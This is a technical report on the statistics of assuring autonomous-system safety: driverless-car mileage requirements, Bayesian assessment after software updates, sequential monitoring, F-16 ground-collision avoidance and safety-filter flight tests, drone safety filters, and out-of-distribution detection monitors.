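A 95% confidence level means that a fleet with a true rate of $r$ or worse would produce a record this good at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below $r$. To calculate that chance, an assessor must start with some belief about the rate before seeing the record.

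### Why testing before release falls short

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

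They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

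The other shortcut is to run several separately written versions of the software and multiply their failure probabilities. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate of joint failure were one in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. A learned policy and its monitor may also fail in the same situations, in which case multiplying their failure probabilities would underestimate the risk.

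Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no prior belief about a system should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Getting much more assurance than that requires starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and justifying that belief with other evidence.

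Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this kind of arithmetic to driverless cars. Google's test fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. The table gives the miles Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed for three kinds of claim, using US rates from 2013.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
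|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events seen | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, for a fleet that is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the rate that precisely requires about 96 deaths, which is where the 8.8 billion miles come from. With 11 billion miles, a fleet that is truly 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion, it would pass only half the time. A fleet that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles for the same 80% chance.

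Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Today's fleets are much larger, and Waymo's alone has passed 200 million driverless miles, so the smallest figure for deaths is now within reach. The larger figures are still impractical, since a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion. The mileages in the injury and crash columns are far more practical to reach, although a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate.

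These calculations all assume a constant rate and independent events. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical models of driverless-car safety, warns that software updates and changing environments can break both assumptions. Robots that share software can also fail together. If a flooded junction confuses one car, it will probably confuse the next twenty, so a million miles on the same few routes provide weaker evidence of safety than a million miles across a whole city.

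The record also has to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor whose log records that it made an error but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. The paper shows that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Analysts can't determine from even a detailed log whether an intervention was necessary, so they have to estimate that with a model.

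### When the conditions change

A robot's overall event rate depends on where it works as well as how well it works. If $w_i$ is the share of exposure in condition $i$ and $r_i$ is the event rate there, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Suppose a driverless fleet has 0.5 events per million miles on city streets and 4 on freeways. If 5% of its miles are on freeways, its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.675 per million. If the company expands and freeways make up 30% of the miles, the rate more than doubles to 1.55, even though the software is the same.

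The overall rate can also hide a decline in performance. Suppose a bad update raises the rate by 20% on both kinds of road, to 0.6 and 4.8, while the company cuts freeway driving from 30% back to 5%. The overall rate falls from 1.55 to 0.81, so the update appears to have helped.

The same weighting determines how well an old record supports a safety claim about a new use. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious injury, 5% of them on freeways. The whole record supports a rate below 0.3 serious injuries per million miles. But only half a million of those miles were on freeways, so at the same level of confidence, the freeway rate could be as high as 6 per million miles if the streets carry no risk. If the fleet then did 30% of its driving on freeways, its overall rate could be as high as 1.8 per million miles, six times the limit from the whole record. For a warehouse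 robot, the equivalent of the freeway might be a loading dock or a night shift with fewer lights on.

Operators can reduce this problem by recording exposure separately for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method that gives each driving situation its own failure probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Operators must then choose how finely to divide the record. If an operator splits 10 million miles into 1,000 situations, the average situation has 10,000 miles, and even if no events occur in those miles, they support only a claim that the rate is below one event in about 3,300 miles.

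Adjusting incident counts for total mileage helps, but it may not be enough to support a safety claim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined incidents involving driverless cars in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly count stayed almost flat while the number of incidents per million miles appeared to decline. The paper attributes the number of incidents to growing deployment, not worsening safety. But the decline had a p-value of 0.274, meaning a trend at least that strong would appear about 27% of the time even if nothing had changed, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Dividing by total miles also does not correct for a change in where the cars drove.

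### How much old miles count after an update

Driverless cars receive new software many times before they complete hundreds of millions of miles. An assessor who wants to use the record from earlier versions has to decide how far it applies to the new one.

Restarting the count after every update looks like the strictest choice. It treats the old miles as irrelevant, and at 4 million miles a week the fleet would need more than a year to reach 275 million again. Pooling the miles from all versions assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, and one bad update can make that assumption badly wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the harm a faulty fix can do.

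Restarting the mileage count after a fix can be less cautious than keeping the earlier failure in the record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that, when software fails during a test and is then fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose the target is one event per 10 million miles and the failure comes at 5 million. Restarting requires 30 million clean miles, while keeping the failure requires about 42 million more. In this simple calculation, restarting requires more miles if the failure comes late. After a failure at 25 million miles, keeping the whole record requires only 22 million more.

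#### Conservative Bayesian inference

Partial credit lies between restarting and pooling. The best-developed way to calculate it is conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers including Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and Povyakalo have worked on for years. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible event rate, and updates it with the record. Assessors rarely have grounds for such a detailed prior, so in the conservative version they state only what they can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then uses whichever prior fits those statements and is least favourable to the claim.

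Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, begin with a single version of a driverless car. Its developers have an engineering goal of $\epsilon$ deaths per mile, and an assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the car meets it. With a clean record, the least favourable possibility is that a car that misses the goal also misses the required limit $r$, but only just, because this is the hardest case for clean miles to rule out. To be sure of the limit with probability $c$, the fleet therefore needs

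$$n = \frac{1}{r - \epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues set $r$ at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\epsilon$ a hundred times lower. In the table, the figures after one death follow from the standard method and from their more general formula.

| Record | Standard method | Assessor 90% sure the goal is met | Assessor 10% sure |
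|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 275 million miles | 69 million | 476 million |
| One death | 435 million miles | about 1.6 billion | about 2 billion |

The assessor who starts 90% sure needs about 200 million fewer miles, but a single death adds far more than that to the requirement. Part of the reason is that the assessor's stated belief includes the possibility that a good car is almost perfect. If good cars almost never kill anyone, a death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them.

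The starting belief lets the method include evidence that a mileage count leaves out, such as the verification of a simple braking monitor. But if an assessor starts out 95% sure that the car meets the goal, the formula requires no miles at all. The argument then depends entirely on the justification for the 95%, which is hard to provide for a learned policy.

#### Partial credit for the old version

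When a system is updated, Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, a probability $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation works for a car that moves to a new city. The table shows how many more miles are required when the old version has already driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Treatment | Belief about the new version | Further miles without a death |
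|---|---|---|
| Pool the versions | Certain that it is no worse | 0 |
| Partial credit | 99% sure that it is no worse | 19 million |
| Partial credit | 80% sure that it is no worse | about 170 million |
| Restart the count | 90% sure that it meets the engineering goal | 69 million |

Partial credit at 80% oddly requires more driving than ignoring the old record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two rows start from different beliefs. Restarting assumes a 90% chance that the new version meets a very demanding goal, while partial credit replaces that assumption with a weaker one that compares the new version to the old. The remaining 20% of doubt includes the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not. More clean miles on the old version make that possibility more likely, so beyond a certain point they increase the driving required of the new one. An assessor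 who could defend both beliefs could use both and get a less pessimistic answer.

Being 99% sure that an update won't make the car less safe is also a bold claim. By the same $3/r$ rule, a company relying on experience alone would need about 300 updates in a row without a bad one. At one update every two weeks, that would take more than 11 years, and the company would have to detect every bad update. In practice, most of the confidence has to come from simulation and rerunning old tests, which may miss the same problems as before.

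The latest update remains in doubt even after steady improvement across past ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that a falling trend in failures can contain individual updates that made things worse. A forecast based on the trend can't reveal such an update until new failures occur.

#### Releasing in stages

Another response is to limit the harm that a mistaken belief in a robot's safety can do. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes starting with a small amount of operation and using its safe record to justify more. This suits a new type of robot because the risk stays small while the evidence is thin. But expansion has to be slow if experience is the only evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet with $t_0$ miles without a failure and no other evidence of safety has a 95% chance of avoiding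 failure for only about another $0.05t_0$ miles.

Stages are less informative for routine updates. Suppose the company whose fleet drives 4 million miles a week puts new software on 1% of its cars for two weeks. If those cars cover 80,000 miles with no serious events, the company can claim only that the rate of such events is below about one per 27,000 miles. That mileage is enough to catch a version that drives through red lights every day, but not one that doubles the risk of serious injury.

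### How soon a worsening rate becomes visible

Once an update is in service, the operator wants to know quickly if the event rate has risen. If the operator runs a statistical test every week and investigates whenever the result is significant at the 5% level, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% if the weeks are independent and nothing has changed. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the same problem for software that follows an object through video, where a monitor may check every frame.

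Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow an operator to check as often as desired. Suppose the operator wants to detect a doubling of the event rate. Let $m$ be the number of events expected so far at the old rate and $k$ the number that actually occurred. The likelihood ratio

$$L = \frac{(2m)^k e^{-2m}}{m^k e^{-m}} = 2^k e^{-m}$$

measures how much better a doubled rate explains the record than the old rate does. The operator raises an alarm when $L$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 at the 5% level. If the operator expected 4 events and 10 occurred, $L$ is 18.8, just short of an alarm, and an eleventh event would trigger it.

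The test resembles a fair bet. If the rate hasn't doubled, someone who starts with \$1 and bets that it has can't expect to gain money, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching \$20. That limit holds however often the operator checks the score. Statisticians call a running score with this property an e-process.

To find the usual delay, take the logarithm of $L$, which must reach $\ln 20$, or about 3. If the rate has doubled, $k$ will be about $2m$, so the logarithm grows by $2\ln 2 - 1$, or 0.386, for every event expected at the old rate. It reaches 3 after

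$$m \approx \frac{\ln 20}{2\ln 2 - 1} \approx 7.8$$

The operator therefore needs enough operating time to expect about 8 events at the old rate, during which about 16 will occur if the rate has doubled. The table compares an event that used to happen 4 times a week, perhaps a minor collision somewhere in the fleet, with a serious injury that used to happen 0.08 times a week, or about 4 times a year. Each row assumes a test designed to detect the size of increase shown in that row.

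| True increase | Baseline events needed | Delay at 4 a week | Delay at 0.08 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 28 | 7 weeks | nearly 7 years |
| Doubling | about 8 | 2 weeks | nearly 2 years |
| Tripling | 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 days | about 7 months |

These delays are typical, but any particular one can be much shorter or longer by chance. They also assume that the rate was already higher when the test began. If a test has been running for years on a safe fleet, $L$ will have fallen far below 1 and will take a long time to recover. Operators can deal with this by starting a new test at each release, but with ten releases a year, the chance of at least one false alarm may reach 40%. And if releases are only a few weeks apart, a test for serious injuries will never run long enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

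The operator may not know how large an increase in the event rate to look for. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a test that averages the likelihood ratio over many possible higher rates and raises an alarm when the average reaches $1/\alpha$. It applies to a series of tasks, each of which either has a safety event or does not. The limit on false alarms holds as long as the chance of an event on each task, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below the baseline. The tasks don't have to be independent, which makes the test useful for robots whose failures come in clusters. However, a test spread over many possible increases usually takes longer to detect any particular one.

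Researchers are also using sequential tests before release. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing two robot policies in which researchers can stop testing as soon as they have enough evidence. The method can also use scores that are more informative than success or failure, so it needs fewer trials. A fleet operator could similarly score how close each near miss came to a collision instead of counting only collisions.

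The baseline is often the weakest part of the calculation for a fleet in service. If a fleet had 4 serious injuries in 50 weeks, its measured rate is 0.08 a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.20. The true rate could be double the measured one even before any update. The expected count $m$ must also reflect how much the fleet drives and where. In the earlier freeway example, the move to 30% freeway driving would eventually trigger an alarm for an operator who expected 0.675 events per million miles, even though nothing was wrong with the new software.

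Operators can shorten the delay by watching events that happen more often, such as hard braking or interventions by the safety monitor. This works only if those events rise and fall with harm. Zhao and colleagues examine disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from a test car, and conclude that they are a poor indicator of safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm only by luck. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers can fall partly because drivers are missing more problems.

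## Tests of safety systems that override a pilot or a learned controller

Fighter aircraft provide the longest service record for a monitor that can take control of a machine. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. It is a form of runtime assurance in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Tests with learned controllers are much newer, and most are simulations.

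### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to the company's page *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot has usually passed out, become disoriented or focused on another task. Cockpit warnings did not solve the problem because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them.

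Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear. The warehouse cart's monitor uses the same logic.

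Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, acts very late. Hobbs and colleagues recount the 2016 rescue of an unconscious student pilot whose F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The student did not respond to an automatic voice calling "altitude" and then "pull up", or to the instructor shouting over the radio. Auto GCAS levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

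Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the development programme flew 103 test flights before the system entered service, with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. By the $3/r$ rule, this implies a failure rate below about 1 in 560 at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of dive the test team chose to fly. The designers expected the system to do less well in service and aimed to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

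A pilot can also interfere with a recovery. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, quotes NASA's Mark Skoog on early tests in which pilots could always override the autopilot. A 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, and the F-16 system still has an override.

### Counting saves

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with 12 saves, which spared 12 F-16s and 13 pilots because one aircraft had two people on board. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals in December 2026 while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers.

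Counting saves is harder than counting crashes, because investigators have to judge what would have happened without the system. According to Asia Times, an Air Force spokesman said that reviewing one possible F-16 save could take up to three months.

Investigators can also disagree about whether a safety system prevented a crash. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counted as saves. Lockheed Martin counted only one of them.

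| Incident | What the software did | Lowest point | Air Force Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | Sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered | 1,430 feet above sea level | Save | Not counted |
| Alaska, June 2020 | Took control and pulled up | About 2,600 feet above the ground | Save | Save |
| Pacific, March 2021 | Took control and pulled up | 1,730 feet above the water | Save | Not counted |

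A Defense Department safety office examined mishap reports and pilot interviews for three incidents and accepted only the one in Alaska. Lockheed Martin followed that office's conclusion. The Air Force Safety Center had also reviewed the three incidents, together with the office that manages the F-22.

The F-22's simpler version of the system is part of the difficulty. On the F-16, the software waits until a recovery is barely possible, so an activation is evidence that a crash was close. On the F-22, the pilot sets a fixed minimum altitude, and the software acts to keep the aircraft above it. An activation shows that the aircraft was about to drop below that altitude, but the pilot might still have had time to recover. For the F-22, Lockheed Martin also lacked the kind of onboard data it uses to analyse F-16 activations.

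The time each pilot had can be roughly estimated from the published figures. In the 2016 incident, the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when the alert sounded at 1,540 feet, so it was about 10 seconds from the water. In 2021, the aircraft was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 miles per hour when the software took over at 4,520 feet. At that rate of descent, the pilot could have started the same recovery about two seconds later and still missed the water. Whether the software saved the aircraft depends on whether the pilot, who was searching for another aircraft, would have noticed the dive within those two seconds.

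A count of saves, even an undisputed one, leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot give a detection rate. Ground collisions per flying hour, before and after installation, would be a better measure. Shapiro describes an earlier use of flying hours in the system's history. The Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s based on accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study he had received contained no denominators. When he added flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from human limits rather than combat or mechanical failure.

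The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes one of its specialists as saying that the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the main group of F-16s that carry it. But the laboratory helped develop the system and does not give collision rates from before and after installation.

### Counting unnecessary interventions

Engineers need to measure how often a safety system intervenes without good reason, as well as whether it prevents accidents. A system that pulled up at every descent would prevent ground collisions but make landing impossible. For Auto GCAS, engineers did this before release by studying when pilots themselves would pull up. Lyons and colleagues describe flights in which pilots flew towards terrain and recovered at the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

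The result was a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and the last point where the aircraft can still clear the ground. An automatic recovery should start within this window. This avoids the problem with saves, because nobody has to guess whether a particular pilot would have recovered without the system.

Unnecessary interventions can make a system less safe if they lead people to switch it off, as pilots can with Auto GCAS. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as an automatic recovery approaches, which helps pilots anticipate it. But the researchers warn that a pilot who trusts the system too much could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before.

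A system that rarely bothers fighter pilots may still be a nuisance in other aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) tested a NASA version tuned for light aircraft and found that it prevented 98.5% of ground collisions in over 60,000 simulated conditions. But when run on records of more than 8,000 real flights, the software would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially around airports, where aircraft approach the ground on purpose.

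Those records cover a little over 3,000 flying hours. US light aircraft and other general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2019, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024). At that rate, there would be about 0.03 fatal accidents of any kind in 3,000 hours, so the software would have disrupted roughly 80,000 flights for every fatal accident. Only some of those accidents are ground collisions.

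LeClair and colleagues got better results from an experimental system based on NASA software, which they describe as low-nuisance over 53 flights. If 30% of those flights had included a needless intervention, that would be about 16 flights, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The software version, the tuning or the flying may have differed.

A filter that adjusts commands gradually might make it easier to prevent crashes without nuisance activations. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that a simulated version of Auto GCAS avoided 99.88% of ground collisions without nuisance activations. Tests of such filters on full-size aircraft have only recently begun.

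### A filter that shares control with the pilot

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe were the first flights of a control-barrier-function filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. They made five flights with the US Air Force's test pilot school in September 2024, using VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can also fly. A human pilot flew the aircraft throughout.

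The filter, called Guardrails, repeatedly simulates an escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its altitude. The software finds the smallest safety margin $h$ during the simulated manoeuvre and at its end, and then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{turn}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

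Far from every limit, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At a limit, it reaches 1 and the software takes over completely. The number $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the software begins to act. When $\beta h$ is 0.7, the pilot and the software each supply about half the command. This blend is simpler to compute than the quadratic program in most barrier-function filters.

The tests covered three kinds of limit, separately and in combination. The g-force had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, the altitude had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the aircraft could not cross a virtual boundary in the sky. The pilot deliberately tried to break each one:

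- When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the software capped the command at 4 g. The measured force went over the limit by only a fraction of a g.
- When the pilot flew straight at the boundary, the software turned the aircraft until it was flying parallel to it. The pilot then tried to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the software had almost complete control and held the aircraft on course.
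- When the aircraft reached the boundary and the altitude floor at about the same time, the software let the pilot pull up from the floor but held the commanded force to 4 g.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the aircraft briefly exceeded the g-force limit in some of them. The controls' response was more complicated than the filter's model of it, so capping the command did not exactly limit the force. A slightly lower cap would have left room for this error.

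The flights also showed that when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the software. Giving the software more control near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. The filter also started to act relatively far from the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

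After 14 successes in 14 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 81% at 95% confidence. The tests were also less dangerous than real emergencies, because the floor and boundary were imaginary and crossing them would not have caused a crash.

These results are some evidence of how the filter would work with an AI controller, because the filter treats a command the same way whatever its source. A pilot trying to break the limits may also be a harder test than an AI that only makes occasional mistakes.

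However, the bobbing shows that the aircraft's behaviour near a limit depends on the controller as well as the filter. A learned policy could change its commands much faster than a person moves a stick, or respond badly when the aircraft doesn't follow those commands. The safety proof also assumes that a small change in the aircraft's state never causes a jump in the controller's command. A policy that chooses between a few fixed actions can violate that assumption.

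Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that AI has since flown the same aircraft in 27 intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The flights were meant to show that the AI could act on real sensor data, so they do not establish how well Guardrails would restrain it.

### Correcting the input to a learned drone policy

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) tested safety filters on a learned policy, but only in simulation. About 65 delivery drones flew along fixed routes that crossed and merged. Once a second, each drone's policy chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The policy had learned to keep the drones apart using accurate satellite navigation, and the researchers then gave it false positions and speeds.

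The errors were the worst possible within a set limit, chosen to make drones appear farther apart and to hide that they were approaching each other. At the highest error level, each drone's position could be wrong by up to 60 metres in each direction on the map, and its speed by up to 2 metres per second.

Zongo and Wei compared two filters that both start by calculating the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported positions and speeds. Suppose two drones appear to be 180 metres apart on an east-west line, and the filter allows for an error of up to 42 metres in each position. The drones could be only 96 metres apart, which is within the 100 metres that the study counts as a near midair collision.

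The action filter uses this worst case to check the policy's command. It calculates how the command would affect the distance and closing speed over the next second, and substitutes another command if the safety margin would shrink too quickly. The observation filter instead gives the worst case to the policy as if it were the true situation, and the policy chooses its own response to drones that appear to be 96 metres apart.

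The action filter made no measurable difference. The observation filter reduced near midair collisions by an average of 90% when it allowed for 70% of the maximum error.

| Navigation error, as a share of the maximum | Near midair collisions per run, no filter | With the observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

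Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method plans. The policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, while the action filter checked only one second ahead. The filter could therefore approve a command that led to trouble later, or block a harmless one and disrupt the sequence. At its most cautious setting, it overrode every command when navigation errors were small, and still did not improve safety. The observation filter left the learned sequences intact and started them earlier.

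This action filter used a hand-written safety rule, could choose among only three speed commands, and supervised a policy that had trained without it, so the result doesn't show that action filters are ineffective in general. Zongo and Wei note that action filters can provide a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, whereas the observation filter relies on the policy to respond sensibly. In these simulations, though, a filter built to provide such a guarantee did not reduce the near collisions.

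With accurate navigation, the observation filter appeared to make matters worse, raising the rate from 0.02 to 0.08. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the difference is about 2 events versus 8, which chance could produce roughly one time in nine. An increase is still plausible because the filter gives the policy false positions in place of correct ones. An operator would also have to choose the size of the correction without knowing the true error. When the filter allowed for only 10% of the maximum error, it gave little protection against errors of 25% or more.

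The simulation assumed that each drone's heading was always correct. Zongo and Wei warn that someone who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on approach look like a crossing. They tested only one policy and did not measure how much the extra caution would delay deliveries.

### Measurable hazards and known escapes

All of these tests involved a few hazards that software can express as numbers, such as height above terrain, g-force, or the distance between two drones, and the software had a short list of possible responses. Auto GCAS had the best conditions because terrain does not move and the same pull-up works almost everywhere.

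Midair collisions between fighters are harder to prevent than collisions with the ground because the other aircraft is not on a stored map. They account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. In 2017 the laboratory successfully flight-tested a system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but it could not enter service without a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions.

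The drones had the opposite problem. Software could estimate the distance between them even with poor navigation, but whether a drone should slow down or speed up depended on the surrounding traffic. A driverless car at a busy junction can face both problems at once if a van hides a pedestrian and another car is following too closely for hard braking to be safe.

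## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs and setting alarm thresholds

A collision avoidance system can compare an aircraft's height with a stored map, but no simple measurement shows that a camera image is unlike anything in a network's training data. The monitor instead scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Experiments have exposed two difficulties. The network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, and engineers have to choose the threshold before they know what the robot will encounter.

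Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. Such an input can still fall within the robot's operational design domain (ODD). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the detector to learn it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that appears often in the training data, and an OOD check would probably miss this failure.

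### Scoring an input

Before a neural network gives an answer, it converts an image into a list of numbers called features. Images of the same kind of object usually have similar features, so a distance-based monitor can store the average features of each class, such as cars or pedestrians, and measure how far a new image is from the nearest average. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines in its squared form as

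$$M(x) = \min_k \, (h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_k)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, $\mu_k$ is the average for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 and another, independently, by about 10. A difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the score in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

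The Mahalanobis formula assumes that the features of every class follow a bell curve with the same spread. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the method works much better on some networks than on others, and traced this to violations of the assumption. The features varied widely in size, and rescaling them to a common size improved detection in tests on 44 networks.

An uncertainty-based monitor can use the network's output instead. A classifier gives each possible answer a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into values that add up to 1:

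$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 98%, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give only 51%. With a threshold of 70%, only the second set of scores would trigger an alarm.

Maximum softmax probability, which flags an input when the network's highest class probability is low, takes almost no extra computation, but a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. Every answer available to the network is wrong, but one may still get a high probability. Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ, which takes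 more computation.

### Catching errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, and the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is unclear. In one of their examples, a network classified 94% of ordinary images correctly, 80% after moderate brightening and 38% after extreme brightening. If the moderately brightened images count as unfamiliar, a monitor that rejects them all discards four correct answers for every wrong one.

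To test how much this matters, they used their knowledge of where each image came from to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine unfamiliar sets, which contained new kinds of object, altered images or deliberate attacks. They tested each pairing on two networks, making 54 scenarios.

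The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It did worse on altered images and attacks than on new objects, and it rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

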